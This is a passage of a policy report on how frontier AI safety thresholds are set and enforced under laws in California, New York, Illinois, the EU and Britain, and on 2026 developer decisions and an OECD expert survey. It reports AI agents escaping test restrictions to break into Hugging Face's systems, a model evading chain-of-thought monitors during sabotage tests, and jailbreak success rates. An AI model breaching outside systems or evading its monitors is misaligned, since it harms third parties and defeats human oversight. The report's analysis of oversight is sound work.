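In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, published *Trust but Verify*, a study of how to put SB 53 into practice (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026). *Trust but Verify* defends the law as a way out of an "evidence dilemma". If lawmakers act before they understand a new technology, they may lock in bad rules, but if they wait, people may get hurt. SB 53 makes developers produce evidence that can inform stricter laws later. The study calls the law a first step and calls for California to develop a stronger supply of evaluators, get enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that automate AI research.

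The law's text has a gap that supports their concern about incidents. In the year after SB 53 passed, they report, models exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. But the law requires a developer to report an incident only if it fits one of four definitions. Two require a death or injury, a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk to have occurred, and the fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring. An agent that broke into a company's database without hurting anyone or deceiving its developer might not qualify. California could then fail to learn of a near miss that should prompt a review of whether a threshold is too high.

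Each year from January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must also recommend whether to change the law's definitions of a frontier model and a large developer, after hearing from academics, industry, the open-source community and government. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general update the definitions by writing rules, but FPF notes that the final version leaves changes to the legislature. Wider input therefore helps decide which companies the law covers, but each company still chooses its own safety thresholds.

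Few people understand both the technology and the law. One of the report's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the developers' reports. Another now works at Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers is at OpenAI. The state gains expertise when it hires such people, but it has to compete for them with the companies it oversees.

### New York and Illinois

New York came closer than California to fixing a threshold in law. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, would have prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The bill did not quantify "unreasonable risk", but a court could have applied the standard even to a developer that had fully followed its own framework.

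Governor Kathy Hochul approved the bill on 19 December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The amended version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, drops the prohibition. It also omits third-party audits and whistleblower protections and sets lower fines than the original proposal, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

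The main addition is a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. It will oversee the law and can make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), which gives the starting date as 1 January 2027. The office can add detail without waiting for a new statute, which suits a technology that changes quickly. But using general rulemaking power to reintroduce a prohibition that the legislature had just removed would be risky, because a developer could challenge it in court.

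Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law's definitions and its wording on thresholds are almost the same as California's, but from January 2028 large developers will have to hire an outside auditor every year.

Auditors must have access to technical expertise in frontier model safety. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted versions of published documents and any other material reasonably necessary for the audit, but the developer may require it to read them on the premises and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a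 summary and a redacted copy. State agencies are also entitled only to a redacted copy, which makes it harder for them to check the auditor's work.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires the auditor to assess the developer's internal controls and determine whether the developer "has substantially complied" with its duties, which include following its own framework. Like the yearly reviewer of Anthropic's procedures, the auditor could catch a skipped test but would not have to question a reckless threshold. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

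### Who audits the auditors

In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Even if both follow the rules, an auditor who annoys the developer may not get next year's contract. At a California Senate hearing in autumn 2026, Rif Saurous of METR described "soft pressure" on evaluators to stay on good terms with developers, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

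California's two newest laws aim to organise this profession. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Newsom signed both in 2026 and told state agencies in September to speed up work on them, as Random Lengths News reported. The laws cover who may check a developer, but they do not set the level of risk to judge a model against.

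The recommendations Newsom presented in November would fill several of these gaps. Developers would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, against baseline standards set by the state. The state would license verification organisations and could revoke the licence of one that lost its independence or expertise. His advisers also suggested that officials consider assigning auditors to developers, so that a company could not choose a lenient one. Critical incidents would have to be reported within 48 hours. These are still proposals, and the legislature was not due to return until 7 December.

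The table compares the laws as signed. In Europe's case it describes what a signatory of the Code must do.

| Law | Who sets the threshold | Who checks it | What the developer must disclose | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Developer, which must justify it to the AI Office | External evaluators in most cases; AI Office | Full framework and model reports to the AI Office; summaries to the public where necessary | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million; restriction or recall of the model |
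| California SB 53 | Developer | No required audit; attorney general can sue | Framework, summaries of assessments, incidents within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Developer | New state office; no required audit | Safety framework, transparency reports, incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 (framework and audits from 2028) | Developer | Yearly independent auditor; attorney general can sue | Framework, summaries, redacted audit report, incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |

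### Keeping a promise and obeying a limit

A duty to follow one's own framework can discourage developers from making strict promises. Suppose a developer in California has promised not to release a model without strong safeguards if the model would at least triple a terrorist group's chance of making a biological weapon. A second developer there has made the same promise but set the threshold at a sixfold increase. Each then trains a model that raises the chance fourfold and releases it with weak safeguards. Only the first developer has broken the law, although the two models are equally dangerous. A company's lawyers may therefore advise it to promise less, or to word its promises so vaguely that nobody can prove it broke them.

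The first developer could also change its threshold without anyone's permission, and SB 53 would give it 30 days to publish the change, the same period that OpenAI's newer framework allows. It could raise the threshold on 1 March, release the model on 10 March, and wait until 31 March to explain the change. It would have to publish a summary of its risk assessment by the day of the release, so an attentive reader might suspect the change before it was explained. A limit in a statute would apply to both developers, and only the legislature could loosen it.

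Even so, legally requiring developers to keep their promises is an improvement on leaving it voluntary. A manager who wants to ignore an inconvenient test result now has to consider the attorney general as well as the company's reputation. Publication also lets outsiders compare thresholds and ask why one developer tolerates more risk than another. This requires specific thresholds, which is why Singer, Ziosi and colleagues treat the amount of detail in a framework as one of California's important early choices.

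*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) makes a serious case for governments to begin mostly with high-level principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", rather than specific rules, such as a requirement to follow a particular test protocol. Rules are easier to enforce and give developers more certainty, but they go out of date and encourage companies to tick boxes. Principles adapt better when a regulator does not yet know which behaviour would make a model safe. The paper also recommends that regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers follow the principles, and that governments urgently build up regulators' expertise. The law should probably become more specific over time.

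The recommendation assumes that the risks are poorly understood and safety practices are still immature. It also assumes that developers are best placed to invent better practices, even though their incentives differ from the public's, and that regulators know too little to write detailed rules but enough to judge whether a company's practices are adequate. Its proponents accept that more rules might be better from the start if any of these assumptions is wrong.

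California has adopted only part of this plan. It requires developers to have a framework, but gives no official the job of deciding whether the framework is good enough. The plan relied on that close oversight to offset the developers' incentives. Illinois adds an outsider who examines the developer closely, but mainly to check whether it complied. The European arrangement comes closest to the plan because the AI Office can examine the developer's reasons and demand changes, though it may not have the expertise to win such an argument with a frontier developer.

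The argument for flexibility is also stronger for tests than for the acceptable level of risk. Tests for dangerous biological knowledge can become obsolete within months, so it makes sense to let developers improve them without asking a legislature. But the number of deaths the public will risk for the benefits of a new model does not change with every release. If a government set the acceptable level of risk, an official could measure a developer's framework against it, even if that level could not yet serve as a strict legal limit.

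### Britain without a frontier AI law

Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release, but only if developers hand them over. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026), the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs on 13 October 2026 that the institute does not certify models and cannot block a release, even if it considers the model dangerous. Cat Little, the most senior official at the Cabinet Office, confirmed that the whole system was voluntary for now.

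At the same hearing, MPs on the House of Commons business committee asked what the companies would do if the intelligence agencies MI5, MI6 or GCHQ, or the AI Security Institute, warned them that a model was dangerous. Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI said the company would investigate immediately, with the highest priority. If it controlled the model, it could pause deployment or training, or decide not to release it. Lord Booth-Smith of Anthropic said his company would withdraw a model if an agency presented convincing evidence of danger. Both added that their companies do not always control models that other companies host, according to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*.

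These answers are reassuring about a clear emergency. A company that ignored an explicit warning from MI5 and then contributed to an attack would face serious consequences, even without a statute. In a less obvious case, the developer would decide whether the evidence was convincing. If AISI put the chance of a serious attack at 1 in 1,000 and the developer put it at 1 in 100,000, neither would have to accept the other's estimate. No public authority has said what chance would be too high, and the developer could release the model while the two still disagreed.

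The companies did not agree on whether this should change. Booth-Smith wanted mandatory rules, and Duff Gordon supported making at least some elements mandatory, beginning with incident reporting. Google DeepMind's representative said its priority was working on standards, and Meta's welcomed Britain's existing regulators for individual sectors. A developer may support mandatory rules because it worries about less careful competitors or expects to help write the rules, and MPs cannot infer from its support where the threshold should be.

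On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found ten gaps in British safeguards and put the lack of defined harms and risk thresholds first. It concluded that decisions about acceptable risk "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". Under its proposals, AISI would supply the technical evidence and a separate regulator would enforce the limits, with powers to pause risky training and delay or prohibit a release (Society for Computers & Law, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*). Separating the two roles would let AISI's scientists report an awkward finding without also having to decide whether to stop a company's product.

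The government does not have to accept a select committee's recommendations. About two weeks later, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, argued that the future of AI "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public", and announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair. He asked developers to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, but they could decline.

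## What happened when developers applied or changed their thresholds

Since the laws leave safety thresholds to developers, it matters what developers do when a model nears a threshold or a rule becomes hard to keep. Anthropic and OpenAI publicly made five such decisions in 2026. An older case shows how a company can bypass an approval body altogether.

### A test that skipped the safety board

In late 2022, Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on users in India. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve major new models before release. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* that Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval for the test, which some OpenAI staff believed used the unreleased GPT-4. Microsoft at first denied using GPT-4, but later confirmed that it had run small tests with an early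 version and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand.

OpenAI's independent directors learned of the breach by accident. According to Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025), a book about Sam Altman, an employee told one of them in a hallway after a long board meeting in which no executive had mentioned it.

This rule only required Microsoft to ask the board first, so no one had to interpret a difficult test result. But Microsoft already had the model, and the board depended on the two companies to tell it what they were doing. An approval rule works better if technical controls prevent staff from releasing a model until the approval is on record.

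### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more capable models if its safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Under the new version, Anthropic relies more on publishing plans for safety work and regular reports on the risks of its models.

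Anthropic's reasons for this change concerned its competitors, not a test result. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping would not help anyone, and that unilateral commitments made little sense while others were moving ahead quickly. On this reasoning, if the most careful developer stops, less careful ones will build the most capable models. Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, saw the change as a sign that methods of assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. Anthropic's board had to approve the change, but no outsider did.

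Under the new condition, the promise to stop lapses when developers are close together, which is when competitive pressure is greatest. Suppose three developers are within two months of each other, and each privately thinks the risk of continuing is too high. If two months is not a significant lead, a rule like Anthropic's would not require any of them to stop. This is close to the real situation, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in November that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

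Anthropic still held a model back after dropping the promise. In October, Amodei wrote that the company had kept Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post otherwise scathing about the company. So dropping a written promise does not prove that a company has become reckless, but outsiders can no longer point to a broken promise if Anthropic chooses not to hold a model back next time.

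Anthropic also keeps a separate framework to comply with California's SB 53. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as evidence that a developer will write one document for the law and another "for real". A stricter promise that doesn't appear in the compliance framework may fall outside SB 53's penalties.

### Just short of the threshold for novel weapons

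Anthropic's policy sets one threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for help with novel ones. A model reaches the higher threshold if it could significantly help attackers, such as a moderately resourced team with expert members, to make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes like the Covid-19 pandemic. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Mythos 5 (a report on the model's tests and safeguards) that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but concluded that it had not reached the threshold for novel weapons. In September, Anthropic came to the same conclusion about Opus 5.5.

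Both statements about Mythos 5 can be true, because a model might save a well-funded laboratory months of work on a known disease without helping it create anything worse than past pandemics. But the two statements are close enough that much depends on what counts as "novel" and how much help is "significant". Anthropic wrote these definitions and also decided that its models did not meet them. As a signatory of the European Code of Practice, it has to justify such decisions to the AI Office, but it does not need the Office's agreement before releasing a model.

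In October, Anthropic's Lord Booth-Smith told MPs that the company considered its released models safe with the protections it had in place. He said the immediate risk was in cybersecurity, but that models might cause real harm by helping people create biological or chemical weapons, according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*.

In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI rated its model Astra High but not Critical for biological and chemical risks. One test for the High level covers practical laboratory knowledge that is hard to find in print. Astra scored 63%, below the indicative threshold of 80%, but it had refused many of the questions, perhaps because of its safety training rather than a lack of knowledge. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. Whether Astra exceeded the threshold therefore depended on how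 OpenAI scored refusals, and the company chose the more cautious method.

For the Critical level, OpenAI was replacing two of its three tests with three new ones. It called the thresholds for the new tests preliminary and based them partly on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra stayed below the indicative thresholds on all four current tests. It came closest on predicting how well variants of a harmless virus assemble, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. Astra also scored below the thresholds on both tests OpenAI was replacing, so changing the tests did not change its rating, though it could have for a model closer to the thresholds.

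OpenAI also held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity experts to work out which abilities it should worry about at the Critical level. This gave outsiders some influence on how a risk was translated into a capability, but OpenAI still chose the tests and the scores.

### Astra reaches the Critical level

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can break into "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Without waiting for proof, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and continued testing.

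Astra got a perfect score on a public test of turning known software flaws into attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of these flaws in training, so it built a second test from flaws that became public later. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had known about. OpenAI's experts then asked it to attack a widely used web browser in a laboratory, without suggesting how to do it. It succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official version.

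Tests by an outside security company, Irregular, had more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. A developer that wanted to avoid the Critical label could have relied on this finding, or argued that success against a browser and an operating system does not amount to "many" systems. OpenAI instead used its discretion to apply the rule more strictly, and announced on 1 September that Astra met the threshold.

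OpenAI's framework allowed it to release Astra despite the Critical label if the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but the framework gives no number for what is sufficient. The Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on an internal report, and OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were good enough. The public got a summary of the report, without details that could help attackers. On 3 September, 27 days after the first warning, OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations. Paying ChatGPT users were to get it within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

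OpenAI restricted what people could do with Astra more than how many people could use it. In one test, OpenAI asked Astra to write sample attacks that prove a flaw is real. Astra completed 2.4% of the requests with the standard safeguards and 92% with the access that OpenAI gives to vetted security workers. The safety of the release therefore depends heavily on how well OpenAI checks who these workers are.

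Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also block some legitimate work on fixing security flaws. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model* (2026) quotes Altman, who had argued in August that it was not a good strategy "to keep powerful models to a chosen few". Hospitals and small companies that need to defend themselves might agree with him, while people who fear an attack might prefer a narrower release, and OpenAI weighed these interests on everyone's behalf.

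The evidence on the safeguards was encouraging but incomplete. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick the model into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each request had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried twenty times would have an 83% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.915²⁰ ≈ 0.83). But one forbidden answer is usually not enough for a serious attack, and OpenAI has other protections, including separate monitoring systems. Four outside companies that tried to break the safeguards found no method that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure.

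Another safeguard monitors Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Yet OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. But the institute had limited time and did not test whether Astra could actually do so, and the question was still open when OpenAI released the model.

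The Dukakis Institute, a think tank, credited OpenAI with disclosing "unusually well, including facts against its own interest". It objected that OpenAI had defined the Critical threshold on its own scale and had also done the assessment. Outsiders cannot tell whether another developer's highest level means the same thing. Publishing more test results would not solve this, because other developers may use different tests and definitions.

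### New rules after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) got around their restrictions and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had switched off its usual production safeguards for the test and later found that they would probably have prevented the incident. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra itself was not involved.

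The incident exposed a gap in the framework. OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, High in cybersecurity, a level that requires safeguards only before release. This threshold rested on the assumption that a High model would mainly be dangerous once customers could use it, but the agents did their damage before release, in a test meant to measure their abilities.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. It isolated risky work more strictly from the internet. It also extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

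Under the new procedure, OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags something worrying. If the alert is among the most serious, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, they are expected to stop the activity. An agent can do a lot of harm in an hour, but stopping when in doubt is the right default. By contrast, OpenAI's leadership can go ahead with a release despite remaining doubts.

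OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. Its president, Greg Brockman, said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects to work on security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, after deciding that its new requirements were in place.

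OpenAI itself decided on the August pause and set the standard for ending it. Its announcement does not mention the Safety Advisory Group or the board, so outsiders cannot tell who first argued for the pause or whether anyone objected. They know more about the incident, because OpenAI published a technical report and METR published its own investigation of how the agents had behaved.

In September, OpenAI also paused training and testing of its most capable models for safety and security work. It later cited the resulting competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's Duff Gordon told MPs that the model "didn't refuse enough" and "hadn't progressed enough with alignment", meaning it did not behave reliably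 enough as its developers intended. He presented the decision as evidence that OpenAI takes safety seriously.

It probably is evidence of that, since OpenAI gave up a planned release. But the High and Critical thresholds concern what a model can do, not how often it refuses or how well it behaves. Duff Gordon's explanation does not give the score the model needed or how far it fell short. LBC reported that OpenAI had scrapped the release, while OpenAI wrote in November of "holding back" models like this one when it needs more time. If OpenAI later releases a revised version, outsiders will struggle to tell whether the model improved or OpenAI lowered its standard.

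By November, OpenAI had also concluded that it should train frontier models without live internet access. It had changed its rules within weeks of a serious incident, much faster than any of the public processes that set nuclear or industrial risk limits. But rules made in response to an accident work best against a repeat of that accident, and a limit on biological weapons has to be in place before one happens.

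### Anthropic delays its next model

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to improve its security and the model's alignment, and Amodei said the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". He said that no specific incident had prompted the delay, and he did not claim that a model had reached a capability threshold. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

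Amodei (2026) gives his wider reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay that also proposes legislation. He rejects a full stop to AI development as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He thinks developers can build AI safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. According to thezvi, Amodei doesn't explain in the essay why he believes this or how he would find out if he were wrong. A promise to stop is hard to rely on unless the company says what evidence would make it stop.

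There was some outside evidence. After reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed much of this to help from AI. The finding supports the case for slowing down, but it does not show that six weeks is long enough or that Anthropic will use the time well.

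Tech Trenches asks how outsiders could know that Anthropic's delay happened, since they had not seen the original start date and will not see training begin. Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, filed on 26 October. Tech Trenches still accepts that something was postponed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Securities law, which is meant to protect people who buy shares, thus gave the public better grounds for believing Anthropic than any AI law did.

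The critic also points out that Anthropic kept releasing products during the delay. It released Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Releasing finished models while delaying the next one is consistent, because more capable models may bring new dangers. But because of these releases, the delay cost Anthropic little revenue at the time. It will lose revenue later if a competitor gets ahead. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" in an industry where companies are so close together.

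Investors did not seem worried by the delay, and Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day of the announcement. Index funds had to buy the shares that day for unrelated reasons, so the rise does not show that investors welcomed the delay, but it gives some reason to doubt that investors will always punish a company for being careful.

Anthropic also introduced a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety, security and alignment research are exempt, but the same experiment can serve both exempt research and capabilities research. For example, a better method of finding mistakes in a model's reasoning makes the model both safer and more useful. Anthropic decides whether such work is exempt.

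### What the decisions have in common

| Decision | What it turned on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's new policy (February) | Competitors' behaviour | Promise to pause dropped |
| Mythos 5 and Opus 5.5 (June to September) | Published capability threshold | Judged not to have reached it |
| GPT-6 Astra (August and September) | Published capability threshold, then a judgement about safeguards | Critical rating; delay, then release with limits |
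| OpenAI's pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra (from July) | An incident; unpublished standards for behaviour | Stricter rules; model held back |
| Anthropic's next model (November) | The company's own view of its readiness | Training delayed by at least six weeks |

Developers did hold models back, to their own disadvantage. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which shows that internal decisions do not always favour a quick release. Insiders could also act quickly. OpenAI announced that Astra might be Critical the day after reaching that conclusion, while an outside committee might have needed weeks just to get access to the tests.

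However, the published thresholds explain only part of this caution. The Critical threshold clearly affected how OpenAI handled Astra, but standards that the companies had not stated in advance as thresholds held up GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's next model. The same discretion lets executives be more lenient than their rules, and February's change shows how a company can remove a rule it finds too burdensome. A different chief executive, or the current one after a bad year, might use that discretion differently.

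Outsiders contributed most where a question had a testable answer. Irregular tested whether Astra could break into real systems, and METR measured how fast Anthropic was moving. No outsider decided how much risk the public should bear from Astra, or whether competition was a good enough reason to drop a promise. The experts who advised OpenAI on its biological tests came closest to setting a threshold, but OpenAI had chosen both the experts and the questions.

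### Decisions that nobody hears about

Five publicised decisions cannot show how often developers' internal safeguards work. Suppose two companies each consider thirty risky releases or experiments in a year, and one stops ten while the other stops one. If each announces a single refusal, they will look equally careful. A company can also look less careful than it is if it rejects a dangerous experiment without announcing it.

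Approvals are even harder to see, because a committee may decide in an afternoon that a test result is not worrying, and nobody outside the company will know the question came up. None of the five cases shows whether a chief executive overruled an internal committee's advice. This may never have happened, the committee may have avoided giving advice it expected the executive to reject, or the company may have kept the disagreement private.

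Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI have raised concerns that the companies' most advanced internal models could become too capable to release safely, according to an Axios report summarised by Business Standard. Some think the companies should restrict access to these models, while others question whether training should continue before safety methods improve. The report relies on unnamed sources, so it is hard to know how common these views are or whether managers acted on them.

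The cases also come from only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, which publish more about their decisions than most developers do. A company that never announces a pause may have had no reason to pause, or may have had reasons and ignored them. Even when a company does announce a delay, its motives are uncertain. The cause can be a safety rule, a shortage of computing power, fear of lawsuits or an approaching share sale, and the company will usually mention safety whatever the cause.

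A regulator could learn much more from a complete yearly count than from another announcement. Each developer could report how many models and experiments it reviewed, how often its committee advised against going ahead, and how often an executive overruled that advice. The regulator could then read the files for a random sample of decisions, including some the developer considered too routine to mention.

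## What surveys and forecasts by experts show

Company executives decided what to do about Astra and Mythos 5, with some help from outside experts. In 2024, researchers asked AI specialists whether companies should have this power. Other studies have tested how accurately experts estimate the risks. The accuracy of these estimates matters whoever sets the thresholds, because a regulator or a panel of citizens would have to rely on much the same ones.

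### Whom experts want to set thresholds

In September and October 2024, Schuett and colleagues ran the first survey on thresholds for advanced AI with the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. They invited 268 members of the OECD's network of AI specialists and 111 AI researchers outside it, and 166 of these 379 experts took part. Participants could rate 98 statements, including five about who should set thresholds, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

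| Who should set thresholds | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Panels of stakeholders | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

Of the five options, respondents on average supported only a stakeholder panel. The survey's example of such a panel had members from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society, as well as people affected by the risks. Respondents disagreed more strongly with having companies alone set the thresholds than with any other statement in the survey.

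On average, respondents also disagreed with governments acting alone, though less strongly. British MPs have since concluded that decisions about acceptable risk must ultimately rest with the government. The two views are compatible if a panel recommends a limit and ministers adopt it, but none of the five statements described that arrangement.

The option with a mean score of −0.03 was a division of labour in which, for example, governments would set the outer bounds and each company would choose its own thresholds within them. A mean near zero can come from indifference or from a split between supporters and opponents, so this score is weak evidence against the idea.

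Schuett and colleagues also asked who should give input. Academic and research institutions scored highest (1.43), followed by civil society (1.28), intergovernmental organisations (1.19), AI companies (1.12) and the people most affected by the risks (1.04). The public scored lowest (0.66), and some respondents doubted that people without technical knowledge could contribute much. Technical knowledge matters less for deciding how much risk to accept than for designing tests, but the researchers did not ask about the two separately.

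Respondents moderately agreed that companies should assess their own models against thresholds (0.79), though they preferred accredited third parties (1.28). Support was lower for companies setting the thresholds (−1.43), but the comparison is not exact because that statement had companies deciding "solely", while the one about self-assessment allowed for someone else to check the result.

### Agreement on the problem, less on the method

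Respondents gave the second-highest rating in the survey (1.54) to the statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set. Only the statement that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds scored higher (1.56). Respondents also agreed that companies may play down risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a threshold (1.44).

A stakeholder panel would reduce the companies' conflict of interest but not remove it, since companies would have seats. Other members may have interests too. For example, a government may want its own developers to succeed, and a university may depend on developers' research grants. The statement about panels did not specify who would choose the members, how they would vote or whether a developer would have to follow their decisions, which makes it easier to agree with.

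Respondents were also much less sure how a panel should set a limit. They gave similar, lukewarm ratings to basing risk thresholds on expert opinion (0.63), on limits from other industries (0.61) and on weighing costs against benefits (0.59). They were neutral about using the risks that people already accept in activities such as driving (−0.02), although British regulators partly justified their industrial limits this way.

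Respondents shared the concern that AI may be too different from other industries to use them as a model (0.82). At a workshop during the French summit in February 2025, where representatives of the nuclear and aviation industries met AI developers, some participants replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss its thresholds.

Experts were just as undecided about whether a risk threshold should work as a strict rule. They strongly agreed that the company should examine a model further before release if it exceeds the threshold (1.49), but the statement that a threshold should not work as a strict rule, because risk estimates are too unreliable, scored 0.00. A panel could therefore agree on a threshold and still disagree on whether exceeding it should block a release.

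Respondents outside the private sector clearly supported a duty to notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold (1.33), while private-sector respondents supported it only mildly (0.50). Those outside the private sector also tended to agree that capability thresholds should follow from risk thresholds (0.70), but private-sector respondents were neutral (−0.08). Companies might therefore accept a seat on a panel but still resist basing their capability thresholds on the panel's view of acceptable risk.

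### Who answered and who did not

All questions were optional, and participation fell from about 160 people at the start to about 113 at the end. Of the 166 participants, 128 rated the statement about companies setting thresholds on their own. Even if the other 38 had all strongly agreed, the mean would have been about −0.6. A similar worst case would lower the rating for stakeholder panels to about 0.4. Drop-out therefore cannot explain the main result, but nobody knows how the 213 people who never took part would have answered.

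The choice of experts matters more. The respondents may be right about stakeholder panels, but many of them belong to groups that would gain influence from one. About 71% of those who described their work were in academia, the public sector or civil society, all of which would have seats on a panel. Only 22% worked in the private sector, and not all of them for AI developers. Nearly half lived in the United States or the United Kingdom.

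Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the questionnaire also had no question about whether thresholds were a suitable tool, which may have suggested that they were. Some respondents raised this doubt anyway. According to an OECD summary (2025), OECD experts who discussed the first results in November 2024 suggested that a threshold makes most sense where risk rises steeply beyond some point. Opinions may also have changed since 2024, because the respondents had not yet seen a developer announce a Critical model or drop a promise to pause.

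To hear from people outside the survey, the OECD ran an open consultation from July to October 2024. Of the 45 participants, 12 stressed the importance of expert assessment and eight stressed the importance of public consultation. Many participants were specialists, including Yoshua Bengio, who also took part in the survey, and Francesca Rossi of IBM, one of the three chairs of the OECD group behind *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*. The responses are therefore weak evidence of what the wider public thinks, which opinion polls measure better.

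### Experts on limits set by a third party

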